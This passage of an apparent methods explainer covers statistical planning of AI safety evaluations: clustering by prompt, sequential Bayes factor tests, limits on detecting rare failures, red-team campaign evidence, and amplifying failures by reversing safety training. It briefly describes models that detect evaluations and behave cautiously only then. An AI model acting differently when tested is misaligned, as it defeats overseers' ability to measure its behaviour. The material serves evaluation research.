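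|---|---|---|---|
| One response per prompt | 521 | 521 | Needs the most prompts |
| Any failure in ten | 180 | 1,800 | Sensitive to errors in ρ |
| Total count, by convolution | about 280 | about 2,800 | Ignores how failures are spread |
| Design effect | 287 | 2,870 | Only approximate |

### Bayesian methods for cluster-randomised trials

The closest existing methods come from *cluster-randomised trials*, which assign whole groups, such as clinics or households, to a treatment. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, as do responses to the same prompt.

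Barragan Ibañez, Lösener and colleagues (2026) plan such trials with Bayes factors in *Design and analysis of behavioral intervention studies*. They fix either the number of clusters or the size of each cluster, then simulate trials to find the smallest value of the other that gives enough power under both hypotheses. Their example is an online course for Nigerian doctors on helping patients stop smoking, with a ρ of 0.054. The calculation took 16.7 minutes and showed that the trial needs 16 clusters of 12 doctors for an 80% chance of a Bayes factor of at least 3, whichever hypothesis is true.

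A safety planner also needs power under both hypotheses, and the two can require very different sample sizes. With 23 clusters and a threshold of 5, 6 doctors per cluster are enough to show that a course works, but it takes 60 per cluster to show that a useless course has no effect.

The software can't plan a safety evaluation in its current form. It compares the averages of two groups on a roughly continuous score and uses a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when there are only a few failures. The overall procedure still applies, but anyone planning an evaluation would have to replace the statistical model with one for rare failures.

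*Design of Bayesian Clinical Trials with Clustered Data* (Hagar and Golchi, 2025) uses data more like clustered pass-fail results. Its example compares two tuberculosis treatments given to whole households and counts serious side effects. The standard treatment causes them in 2% of people, and a rate of 6% would be unacceptable for the new one. The trial needs 115 households if outcomes within a household are weakly correlated, 119 if they are moderately correlated and 129 if they are highly correlated.

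In large trials, the logarithm of the posterior odds changes roughly in a straight line as clusters are added, so the planner can simulate just two numbers of clusters and interpolate between them. This took about 8 minutes per curve, compared with 35 minutes for simulating nine numbers of clusters separately.

The shortcut of drawing a line between two simulated sample sizes would be risky when counting failed prompts, because the chance of a pass zigzags between them. Their decision rule also uses a posterior probability. This is equivalent to a Bayes factor rule when the prior odds are even, but with other odds the planner would have to convert the threshold.

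### When ρ is unknown

The planner rarely knows ρ before testing, so the next table repeats the calculation for different values of ρ, with ten responses per prompt. The full plan allows four failed prompts in every row and keeps the chance of passing above 80% for a system with a 0.5% failure rate.

| ρ | Prompts for a clean run | Prompts for the full plan | Responses in the full plan | Prompts according to the design effect |
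|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 54 | 540 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 77 | 770 | 99 |
| 0.3 | 36 | 123 | 1,230 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 180 | 1,800 | 287 |
| 0.7 | 77 | 263 | 2,630 | 381 |
| 1 | 152 | 521 | 5,210 | 521 |

Underestimating ρ is dangerous. Suppose a planner assumes a ρ of 0.3 and runs 123 prompts, but the true value is 0.6, about what the AIRBench data suggest for Qwen. The failures of a system with a 2% failure rate are then concentrated on fewer prompts than the planner expected, so it passes 30% of the time instead of 2%.

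Guessing too high can make good systems fail the evaluation. If the planner assumes 0.6 and runs 217 prompts, but the true value is 0.3, a system with a 0.5% failure rate passes only half the time.

No limit on the number of failed prompts works for every value of ρ. With ten responses per prompt, an acceptable system fails at least once on 4.9% of prompts if ρ is 0, while an unacceptable one does so on only 2% if ρ is 1. The total number of failed responses is less sensitive to ρ, because its average doesn't depend on ρ. If the planner who wrongly assumed 0.3 had scaled up the 521-trial plan by the design effect, the evaluation would have used 193 prompts and allowed 14 failures in total. A system with a 2% failure rate would then have passed about 4% of the time. Counting failed prompts is therefore more efficient when the planner knows ρ, but counting all failed responses is safer when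 ρ is unknown.

Planners can account for uncertainty about ρ by putting a prior on it. *Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* (Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson, 2023) does this for a trial of care for incontinence after a stroke. The prior came from 16 earlier trials, which eight experts had weighted by relevance. It had a median of 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.33. Planning with the median gave a sample size of 480 patients in 40 stroke units, while averaging the power over the whole prior gave 680 patients.

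High values of ρ affect this calculation most. When Williamson and colleagues rebuilt the prior from the 12 most relevant trials, its median hardly changed, but it put more weight on high values. With 50 stroke units, the sample size calculated from the median was 450 patients under both priors, but the sample size calculated by averaging over all the uncertain quantities, including ρ, rose from 600 patients to 750.

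In the running example, a planner might give equal weight to ρ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 under both hypotheses. The Bayes factor for a clean run is then the average probability of the run at a 0.5% failure rate divided by its average probability at 2%. It reaches 10 after 61 prompts, compared with 53 if the planner assumes that ρ is 0.5. The prior used in the analysis matters more when there are few clusters. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* (Wilson, 2022) compares six vague priors for the variation within and between clusters, using simulated data. The priors gave almost the same result with 25 clusters or more, but with six clusters, one of them gave a noticeably more uncertain estimate of the treatment effect.

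A pilot run can narrow the range, but only if it contains enough failures. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 159 requests, ten attempts per request gave much better estimates of the beta parameters than five, and 50 were nearly as good as 1,000. However, the average success rate in those simulations was 9%, whereas an acceptable system in the 180-prompt plan fails on fewer than three prompts on average. So few failures provide very little information about ρ. Even the five-response AIRBench run left a range of 0.39 to 0.57 for Gemma, which corresponds to plans of about 145 to 205 prompts.

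The planner could therefore estimate ρ from a similar system that fails more often, though the value may not carry over. A cautious alternative is to try a range of plausible values and use the largest sample size that any of them requires, as Barragan Ibañez and colleagues suggest, but Williamson and colleagues warn that this can make a trial unnecessarily large. When counting failed prompts, the planner should also check how often good systems would pass if ρ turned out lower.

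If prompts are plentiful, the easiest solution is to run each one once. The planner then doesn't need to know ρ at all.

### New prompts or more responses

When a new prompt takes no more resources than another response, the evaluator should always choose the new prompt. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) splits the variance of a benchmark score into within-prompt and between-prompt parts, and extra responses per prompt shrink only the within-prompt part. With a ρ of 0.5, they can at most halve the variance, and doubling the number of prompts would also halve it. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a measure of how closely prompts and responses are related. When the total number of responses is fixed and new prompts take no extra resources, one response per prompt minimises the variance.

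However, preparing prompts can add to the cost, since a test task for an AI agent may need its own files, accounts and grading script. The next table gives the cost of a clean run in the running example if ρ is 0.5 and preparing a prompt costs as much as generating ten responses.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Responses | Total cost, in responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 152 | 1,672 |
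| 2 | 102 | 204 | 1,224 |
| 5 | 67 | 335 | 1,005 |
| 10 | 53 | 530 | 1,060 |
| 20 | 43 | 860 | 1,290 |

At these prices, about five responses per prompt is cheapest, and anything from five to ten costs nearly the same. If preparing a prompt costs only as much as one response, the cheapest number drops to one or two. A higher ρ also favours fewer responses per prompt.

The table also shows how quickly the returns from sampling each prompt more times diminish. Using 67 prompts instead of 53 cuts the number of responses from 530 to 335. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (2017) similarly advises medical researchers that a few more clusters can greatly reduce the total number of observations. In simulations for *Bayesian evaluation of informative hypotheses in cluster-randomized trials*, the Bayes factor also depended more on the number of clusters than on their size.

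*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested ways to divide a budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan guided by a 30-question pilot. The guided plan added new questions first, then reworded versions once the new questions ran out.

Sometimes money is better spent on varying the judge than on adding prompts or responses. Messing also analysed three AI judges' scores for 141 responses to safety prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three wordings of the judging prompt cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repeats cut it by only another 5% and raised the cost to 120 times the original. A planner who repeats the system's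 responses but keeps a single judge would miss the error that comes from differences between judges.

Repeating prompts is useful when the evaluator can't get more of them, or when the evaluation concerns only a fixed list of prompts. For a fixed list, the between-prompt part of the variance disappears, so only the total number of responses affects precision. Cheng and colleagues tested this on recorded results from a coding benchmark. They ran all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time, for a total of 1,100 outputs. In 15 of 16 model configurations, their confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from choosing 1,100 runs at random, and the median reduction in width was 31%.

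Repeats also help an evaluator find the prompts that can fail, for example to fix the failures before release. The evaluator can use Broadwater and Broadwater's ranking method to direct the extra responses to the clean prompts most likely to fail. These responses should be left out of the failure count, because including them would make the system look worse than it is.

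## Testing in stages and stopping early

A fixed plan runs the same number of trials on every system, even when the verdict is clear early. Under the 521-trial plan, for example, a system with eight or more failures doesn't pass. A system that fails 10% of the time has its eighth failure after about 80 trials on average, and the remaining 440 or so can't change the verdict. A *sequential design* avoids these trials by checking the results during the run and stopping once they are clear enough.

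The simplest sequential design stops the 521-trial plan at the eighth failure. *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (Wang and Boukai, 2025) describes a rule of this kind for drug side effects, which stops data collection once the number of affected patients exceeds a critical count. Stopping at the eighth failure gives the same verdicts and error probabilities as the fixed plan, because later trials cannot reduce the number of failures. A system with a 2% failure rate then needs 382 trials on average. A good system still has to complete all 521 trials to show that its failures are few. Letting good systems stop early requires a rule that changes the error probabilities.

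### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced the best-known rule, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945. The evaluator updates the Bayes factor after every trial and stops when it first reaches one of two boundaries. If $\alpha$ is the false-alarm probability that the planner will accept and $\beta$ the false-pass probability, Wald's approximate boundaries are

$$\text{pass if BF} \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}, \qquad \text{fail if BF} \le \frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

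Limits of 5% on both errors give boundaries of 19 and 1/19. Boundaries of 10 and 1/10 correspond to errors of about 9% each.

For failure rates of 0.5% and 2%, boundaries of 10 and 1/10 give the following rule.

| Failures so far | Fail if the latest came by trial | Otherwise, pass on reaching trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 152 |
| 1 | – | 244 |
| 2 | 32 | 337 |
| 3 | 125 | 429 |
| 4 | 217 | 521 |

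The pattern continues for higher failure counts. A system that fails two of its first 32 trials fails the evaluation immediately. If the second failure comes later, testing continues, and the system passes if it reaches trial 337 without a third.

The planner can calculate how this rule performs by finding the probability of each failure count that leaves the result undecided at the end of one stage, then using those probabilities to calculate the ones for the next stage. This requires no simulation.

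| True failure rate | Average number of trials | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 167 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 247 | 94% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 308 | 62% | 38% |
| 2% | 181 | 9.4% | 91% |
| 10% | 22 | below 0.1% | above 99.9% |

The averages are far below 521, but part of the saving comes from accepting weaker evidence. A 2% system passes 9.4% of the time, compared with 2.1% in the fixed plan. The sequential test passes a system as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 10, whereas many passes in the fixed plan have a much larger one. (No failures in 521 trials gives more than 2,700.)

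Raising the pass boundary to 50 makes the comparison fairer, because it lowers the false-pass probability to 1.9%. A system at 0.5% then needs about 430 trials on average, and one at 2% needs about 210. So at roughly the same risk of a false pass, the sequential test saves less than a fifth of the trials on a good system and about 60% on a bad one. Its false-alarm rate is higher, about 6% against 0.5%, because the fail boundary is still 1/10.

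Wald's test has no upper limit on the number of trials. With boundaries of 10 and 1/10, about 4% of evaluations are still undecided after 521 trials if the true rate is either of the planned rates, and 13% are still undecided if it is 1%. In practice, the planner sets a maximum number of trials and calls any evaluation still undecided at that point inconclusive.

### One interim look

A design with a single check partway through is easier to run. In *The Bayesian optimal two-stage design for clinical phase II trials*, Kelter and Pawel (2025) add such a check to their method for drug trials. After $n_1$ patients, the trial stops if the Bayes factor favours the hypothesis that the drug is no better than the standard treatment. Otherwise it continues to $n_2$ patients, even if the drug already looks effective.

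The look changes the error probabilities, so the planner has to correct them. Suppose a trial of 40 patients needs 25 responses to show that a drug works, and stops after ten patients if three or fewer have responded. A trial with three responses at the look could still have reached 25, with 22 more among the last 30 patients, but it never gets the chance. The ordinary power calculation wrongly counts such cases as successes. If $c_1$ is the largest count that stops the trial and $c_2$ the count needed at the end, their total probability is

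$$\sum_{i=0}^{c_1}\;\sum_{j=c_2-i}^{n_2-n_1} P(i \text{ responses before the look},\; j \text{ after it})$$

Subtracting this sum gives the true power. The same subtraction, with probabilities for a useless drug, lowers the false-positive probability.

A program then tries pairs of $n_1$ and $n_2$, discards those that miss the targets for power or false positives, and keeps the pair with the smallest expected number of patients when the drug is useless:

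$$E[N] = n_1 s + n_2(1-s)$$

where $s$ is the probability of stopping at the look.

In the lung cancer example, with flat priors and a threshold of 10 for showing that the drug works, the best design checks the results once after 42 patients and enrolls at most 100. If the drug's response rate is exactly 20%, the trial stops at that check 53% of the time, so it needs 69 patients on average, compared with 110 for the fixed design.

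Only part of that reduction comes from the look. Kelter and Pawel prove that adding such a look can't raise the power for a given maximum number of patients, so a fixed trial of 100 patients must also have had 90% power. The fixed method gave 110 because it requires the power to stay at or above the target as more patients are added. Compared with a fixed trial of 100 patients, the look saves about 31%.

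This design would need changes before being used in a safety evaluation. A low response rate corresponds to a low failure rate, so stopping early would mean passing the system early, and tests of bad systems would always run to the end. The example also requires a Bayes factor of only 3 to stop early, so a system would be released on weaker evidence simply because the evaluator looked sooner.

A better version allows either verdict at the interim look and keeps the threshold at 10. Suppose the evaluator using the 521-trial plan checks the results after 260 trials, passes the system if it has had at most one failure, and fails it if it has had five or more. The average number of trials falls to about 355 at both planned failure rates. A system with a 0.5% failure rate passes 90% of the time, and one with a 2% failure rate fails 83% of the time, both slightly more often than before. However,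 the false-pass probability rises from 2.1% to 4.6%, and the false-alarm probability rises from 0.5% to 1.3%.

As with fixed designs, the planner should check the probability of error at the worst-case rate as well as on average. The software guide by Kelter (2026), *Optimal Bayesian calibration for single-arm two-stage Bayes factor designs*, includes a design with an interim analysis after five patients and a maximum of 11 patients. Its false-positive probability averages 3.9%, within the 5% limit, but is 15.6% for a drug exactly at the 20% cut-off.

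### Several looks without simulation

In a *group sequential design*, evaluators check the results after each of several batches. Planners usually simulate such designs, but Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, calculate their properties directly. They convert each Bayes factor threshold into a threshold for the *z-statistic*, which is the number of standard errors between the estimate and the null value. The z-statistics at successive looks approximately follow a joint normal distribution, so a computer can integrate over the results that would stop testing at each look. This gives the probabilities of correct, misleading and inconclusive evidence, and the mean and standard deviation of the sample size.

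One of their examples is a trial of a drug for the blood disorder polycythaemia vera, with looks planned after 50, 100 and 150 patients. The Bayes factor was 9.2 in favour of the drug at the first look and 27.9 at the second. With a threshold of 10, the trial would have stopped at the second look, as it did under the investigators' classical rule. For a 90% chance of strong evidence, a new trial with three looks would need a maximum of 102 patients per group if the drug works and 87 if it doesn't.

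Extra looks at the data reduced the expected sample size but raised the chance of misleading evidence, which stayed below 5% in all the designs Pawel and Held plotted. They conclude that even two or three looks can make a trial much more efficient. Their bell-curve approximation is unsuitable when there are only a handful of failures, but the exact calculation used for Wald's test works for any schedule of looks.

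The choice of hypotheses affects how easily a design can stop early. Pawel and Held find that when the Bayes factor compares two exact values, the z-statistic required to stop starts high and falls as data accumulate. When the hypotheses are "below zero" and "above zero" and the prior is broad, it stays nearly constant. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, use posterior probabilities instead of Bayes factors to show the danger of a constant standard. In their redesign of a sepsis trial, a useless drug had a 1.03% chance of being declared effective at the first look, compared with 0.01% under the O'Brien-Fleming rule that most such trials use. They recommend a stricter threshold for early looks. In a safety evaluation, comparing failure rates of 0.5% and 2% already prevents a pass before trial 152, but a flat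 prior with a 1% cut-off could allow one at trial nine.

### Requiring precision as well

Another approach is to stop testing once the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops once a credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. With a width of five percentage points, it would have saved 57–97% of about 2,000 planned trials in each of nine tests, and the scores changed by 0.6 points on average. Five points is far too wide to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 2%. For rates below 1%, the tool effectively requires an interval five times narrower, but that is still one point wide.

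An estimate can be precise but too close to a limit for a verdict. Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, therefore proposes a dual criterion for stopping. The researcher first chooses a range of values that count as practically equal to the target. Testing stops when the 95% credible interval is narrow enough and lies entirely inside or entirely outside that range.

Kazin simulated 5,000 sequences of up to 1,500 flips of a fair coin, counting anything from 45% to 55% heads as fair and requiring an interval no wider than eight percentage points.

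| Stop when the interval is | Reached a verdict | Wrongly called the coin unfair | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside or outside the range | 98.2% | 6.3% | 521 |
| Narrow enough | 37.9% | 0% | 599 |
| Both | 97.8% | 0% | 627 |

The dual rule does less well near the edge of the range. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, the rule reaches a verdict in only 19% of sequences.

For Bayes factors, Kazin relies on simulations that the psychologist John Kruschke published in 2015. Kruschke checked the Bayes factor after every flip, using a threshold of 3. This test wrongly rejected fairness in just over 20% of sequences from a fair coin and wrongly accepted it in about 40% of sequences from a coin that landed heads 65% of the time.

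Those results are due more to the low threshold than to Bayes factors in general. With the flat prior that Kruschke used for an unfair coin, seven heads in 14 flips is enough for a Bayes factor of 3 in favour of fairness. Reaching 10 would take at least 156 flips. The dual rule doesn't allow testing to stop until the interval is narrow, which takes about 600 flips for a fair coin.

When failures are rare, the precision requirement makes worse systems take longer to reject, because the number of trials needed for a given interval width grows with the failure rate. Suppose the acceptable range is 0 to 1% and the interval must be no wider than 0.8 percentage points. Kazin's planning formula gives roughly 1,200 trials for a system that fails 0.5% of the time, 4,700 at 2% and 21,600 at 10%. A safety planner who likes the dual rule should therefore require precision only for a pass.

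### The dispute over optional stopping

*Optional stopping* means deciding when to stop testing by looking at the results so far. Many Bayesians consider it harmless, while critics point to error rates like those Kruschke reported, but the two sides are talking about different things.

The Bayes factor doesn't depend on the stopping rule. One failure in 244 trials gives a Bayes factor of 10.02 whether the evaluator planned 244 trials or stopped there because the result looked good. The decision to stop depends only on the results already seen, so its probability given those results is the same under both hypotheses and cancels in the ratio. Wang and Boukai call this the Stopping Rule Principle.

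A Bayes factor also keeps its interpretation when testing can stop early, as Wald's test shows. Suppose half of all systems fail 0.5% of trials and half fail 2%. The safer systems pass the test 94.2% of the time and the others 9.4%, so 91% of the systems that pass are the safer kind. Those are odds of 10 to 1, as a Bayes factor of 10 and even prior odds imply.

Error probabilities at a given failure rate depend on the stopping rule, including when the evaluator checks the results. With a Bayes factor threshold of 10, a system that fails 2% of trials has a 2.1% chance of passing if the evaluator checks once, at 521 trials, and a 9.4% chance if the evaluator checks after every trial.

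There is a limit on how much looking can do, though. If the true failure rate is 2%, the expected multiplier for the next trial is

$$0.98 \times \frac{0.995}{0.98} + 0.02 \times \frac{0.005}{0.02} = 1$$

The Bayes factor therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10, no matter how they decide when to stop. This result, *Ville's inequality*, means that a 2% system has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching a Bayes factor of 10, even if the evaluator checks after every trial and never stops testing. *CELEUS* (2026) uses the same principle to evaluate language models with error limits that hold whenever testing stops. By contrast, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value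 is certain to eventually reject a true hypothesis.

The guaranteed limit on false passes depends on the analysis prior for "unacceptable". If that prior is exactly 2%, the limit covers every failure rate of 2% or more, since a higher rate makes the expected multiplier less than 1, but it does not cover a system with a failure rate of 1.5%. If the prior covers a range of rates, the limit applies only to the false-pass probability averaged over that prior, as in a fixed-size evaluation. The prior for "acceptable" can be wrong without weakening the limit, though a poor choice will make good systems slower to pass.

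Early stopping also distorts the observed failure rate. If a system's true failure rate is 2%, 13% of evaluations using Wald's test end with two failures within the first 32 trials, giving an observed rate of at least 6%.

### Stages in an AI evaluation

Drug trials enrol patients over months, which leaves time to check the results along the way. An AI evaluator can start hundreds of runs at once, so testing in batches is usually better than waiting for each result, which wastes time to save cheap runs. In the running example, an evaluator who checks after 152, 244, 337, 429 and 521 trials can pass a system as early as one who checks after every trial, because these are the only points up to 521 at which Wald's test can pass a system. Checking before trial 152 only helps to stop bad systems sooner. Stopping early matters most when each trial is expensive, as with long agent tasks or human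 grading.

The evaluator should wait for every run in a batch to finish before looking at the results. Agent runs that take many steps finish last and may fail more often than quick refusals, so an early look could make the system seem safer than it is. Pilditch's method also requires the test items to be in random order, because otherwise the first batch might contain mostly easy ones.

When each prompt gets several responses, the evaluator should finish whole prompts before each look. In the earlier plan with ten responses per prompt and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5, a system that fails on 2% of responses fails at least once on 5.7% of prompts after all ten responses, but on only 4.5% after five. Counting half-finished prompts as clean would therefore favour a pass. The natural times to look are after 53, 84, 116, 148 and 180 complete prompts.

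Unlike stopping early, adding new attacks partway through changes the failure rate that the trials measure. If a system fails 0.5% of the time on the original prompts and 5% on a new jailbreak, the combined count depends mostly on how many trials of each kind the evaluator ran. Zhou and colleagues point out that cases chosen to expose weaknesses can't support a claim about average performance. Their method instead tests whether any sizeable group of inputs falls below a performance target, sometimes with as few as 20 cases. Passing such an audit shows that the system is robust only if the auditor would have found a weakness if one existed. An evaluator who discovers a new attack should count its trials separately and report both results.

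Ville's inequality covers any number of looks at one running count, but it does not cover discarding a bad result and starting again. With Wald's test at a threshold of 10, a developer who makes up to five fresh attempts with the same 2% system has a 39% chance of getting at least one pass.

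## When failures are too rare to count

The plans so far deal with failure rates around 1%, but some failures matter at much lower rates. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, so a one-in-a-million failure could still happen thousands of times a day. Checking for a rate that low takes millions of ordinary trials, and an evaluator who can't run that many needs a different kind of measurement.

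### How the number of trials grows

Dividing both the acceptable and unacceptable failure rates by ten multiplies the number of trials needed by about ten. The table shows this for the running example.

| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Clean run for a Bayes factor of 10 | Plan that allows four failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 152 | 521 |
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1,534 | 5,230 |
| 0.005% | 0.02% | 15,349 | 52,316 |

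The chance of each verdict is almost the same in every row because an acceptable system averages about 2.6 failures in each of the longer plans.

Kaur uses rates that are closer together, with the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. A run with no failures shifts the odds tenfold toward the acceptable rate after 458 trials if the unacceptable rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. An acceptable system has about a 10% chance of completing such a run. The smallest plan that raises its chance of passing to 80% allows 16 failures and needs 2,675 trials at an unacceptable rate of 1% and about 268,000 at 0.01%.

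### The lowest rate a budget can reach

Kaur turns the clean-run formula around to find the lowest unacceptable rate that a given budget can test. With $p$ as the unacceptable rate, $rp$ as the acceptable one and $\tau$ as the reciprocal of the evidence threshold, the formula becomes $n = \ln\tau / \ln[(1-p)/(1-rp)]$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ and $\ln(1-rp)$ is close to $-rp$. The denominator is therefore about $-p(1-r)$, which gives $n \approx -\ln\tau / [p(1-r)]$. If the evaluator can afford at most $N_{\max}$ trials, setting $n$ to that number and solving for $p$ gives

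$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N_{\max}(1-r)}$$

If the unacceptable rate is below $p_{\min}$, even a run that uses the whole budget without a failure falls short of the threshold. With a threshold of 10 and $r = 0.5$, a budget of 100,000 trials gives a $p_{\min}$ of 0.0046%, or about one failure in 21,700 trials. A budget of 2,100 trials, the size of the largest suite in Kaur's audit, gives 0.22%.

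When the unacceptable rate is far below the limit, a clean run is almost no evidence, and a single failure is stronger evidence. With 520 trials and $r = 0.5$, the two are equally strong at an unacceptable rate of about 0.13%. At 0.1%, a clean run gives a Bayes factor of 1.3 in favour of "acceptable", and one failure gives 1.5 in favour of "unacceptable". Even at much lower rates, one failure never gives more than 2, because a failure is only twice as likely under "unacceptable" as under "acceptable".

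The limit assumes that the trials are roughly independent and that the scoring rule stays fixed. Clustering by prompt raises the limit further. A stricter judge that flags borderline responses raises the measured failure rate, which can bring a category of harm back above the limit. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular category falls below the limit, because the true rates for the most dangerous ones are mostly unmeasured.

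Kaur also says that a way of adapting the tests to the system would overturn the result if it needed fewer trials than the $1/p$ rule implies. Systems that recognise tests would make the problem worse, because if a model switches to one cautious policy whenever it detects an evaluation, extra trials only provide more evidence about that policy.

### Why a prior or another test does not help

If the unacceptable failure rate is one in a million and the evaluator runs 10,000 trials, an unacceptable system has a 99% chance of passing them all, and an acceptable system has a slightly higher chance. Both will usually produce the same record of no failures, so no test, Bayesian or not, can reliably tell them apart.

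*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) works out how many observations any test needs to distinguish two fully specified distributions. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives a shorter proof, with upper and lower bounds that differ by a factor of four. For pass-fail trials with a fixed ratio between the two failure rates, both bounds grow in proportion to $1/p$, so a better test could reduce the number of trials by at most a constant factor.

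A high posterior probability can come almost entirely from a strong prior rather than from the trials. In the example, if the acceptable failure rate is one in two million, 10,000 trials without a failure give a Bayes factor of 1.005, so someone who began 99% sure that the system was acceptable ends up 99.005% sure.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method that exposes this dependence. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, updates every prior consistent with them, and reports the worst result. Suppose they can justify only a 90% probability that the failure rate is at most one in a million. One consistent prior puts 90% of the probability at that rate and 10% just above it. Failure-free trials can't distinguish the two rates, so the worst-case probability stays at 90% however many are run.

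Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They attribute the limits of testing to scarce information, which better statistical models can't fix. Other evidence, such as a proof about part of the system, may still justify a strong prior, but the evaluator should present that evidence separately so others can judge it.

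### A more discriminating procedure

Kaur's own remedy is a procedure that separates good systems from bad ones more sharply. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the procedure draws out a failure if the system is unacceptable, and $q_0$ the probability if it is acceptable. After $n$ independent attempts without a failure, the Bayes factor is

$$\text{BF} = \left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}\right)^n$$

An ordinary benchmark is the special case in which $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the two failure rates. For an adaptive attacker, a whole campaign counts as one attempt. The table uses Kaur's hypothetical rates and includes a single-campaign column.

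| Success against an unacceptable system ($q_1$) | Success against an acceptable system ($q_0$) | Bayes factor after one unsuccessful campaign | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

An unsuccessful campaign like the one in the top row provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the benchmark has to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from 0.05%. The attack success rate that red teams usually report is only $q_1$, which is the same in all three rows.

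To use this, the evaluator has to measure both rates. Kaur recommends measuring $q_1$ on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, but an upper bound on $q_0$ is enough for a cautious Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor should also include the uncertainty in these measurements. Suppose the procedure succeeds in 9 of 10 campaigns against the control and 1 of 10 against acceptable models. With flat priors, $q_1$ then has a Beta(10, 2) distribution and $q_0$ a Beta(2, 10). Two unsuccessful campaigns against the new system give a Bayes factor of 18, compared with 81 if the rates were known to be exactly 90% and 10%. Three give 55 instead of 729. The calculation still assumes that campaigns succeed against the new system as often as they do against either the control or the acceptable models, and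 a model that behaves differently under test would break that assumption. The result also applies only to what a skilled attacker can get and doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will meet a failure.

### Amplifying failures

Another approach is to make the failures common, measure them there, and work back. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, do this for failures that safety training has suppressed. They need two versions of a model, $M$ from before the training and $N$ from after it. At each step of a response, they adjust the probability of every possible next token $u$ (a word or part of a word):

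$$\log p_\alpha(u) = \log p_M(u) + \alpha\left[\log p_M(u) - \log p_N(u)\right] - \log Z_\alpha$$

The last term makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the safer model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Positive values reverse the direction of the safety training and move the model further from the safer one than the earlier model was, so the failure becomes more common.

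The method then has to choose a value $\alpha^*$ at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a straight line. It finds one by measuring how far the model's output has shifted, which requires no grading. Finally, it grades about 1,000 responses at $\alpha^*$. The share that fail gives the rate $P_*$, and the token probabilities of those failures give the slope $s$ of the line. The estimated failure rate of the safer model is

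$$\hat P = P_*\, e^{-(\alpha^*+1)s}$$

In one test, the model Qwen3-8B had to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. At an $\alpha$ of 4.5, it failed in 124 of 1,024 responses, which was enough to estimate a failure rate that would otherwise take hundreds of thousands of responses to measure.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared ALE with direct counts on 41 targets, some with failure rates of a few in 100,000. ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of the direct counts on 37 targets. The typical scatter was a factor of 1.78 for short expressions and 2.36 for whole functions. The worst underestimate was about eightfold, on a task where amplification rarely produced the kind of failure that the safer model makes.

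The main added assumption is that the line stays straight from $\alpha^*$ to −1. If its curvature never exceeds $C$, the bend changes the logarithm of the estimate by at most $C(\alpha^*+1)^2/2$, but the graded responses only give the curvature at $\alpha^*$. The evaluator also needs the full token probabilities of both models. The tests covered one model, a few fixed prompts and short pieces of code, so they don't show how well ALE would estimate a rate across a large pool of prompts.

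An evaluator could put the estimate into a Bayes factor by treating its logarithm as the true value plus a bell-curve error. Suppose the acceptable rate is 0.001%, the unacceptable rate is 0.004%, and the estimate comes out at exactly 0.001%. Ignoring the small average bias, the Bayes factor is

$$\text{BF} = \exp\left[\frac{(\ln 4)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The Bayes factor is 18 with the scatter for short expressions ($\sigma = \ln 1.78$), but only 3.7 with the scatter for whole functions. If the two rates differ by a factor of two, the Bayes factors drop to 2.1 and 1.4. ALE can therefore replace a plan of about 262,000 trials in the most favourable case, but it is too imprecise for Kaur's twofold comparison.

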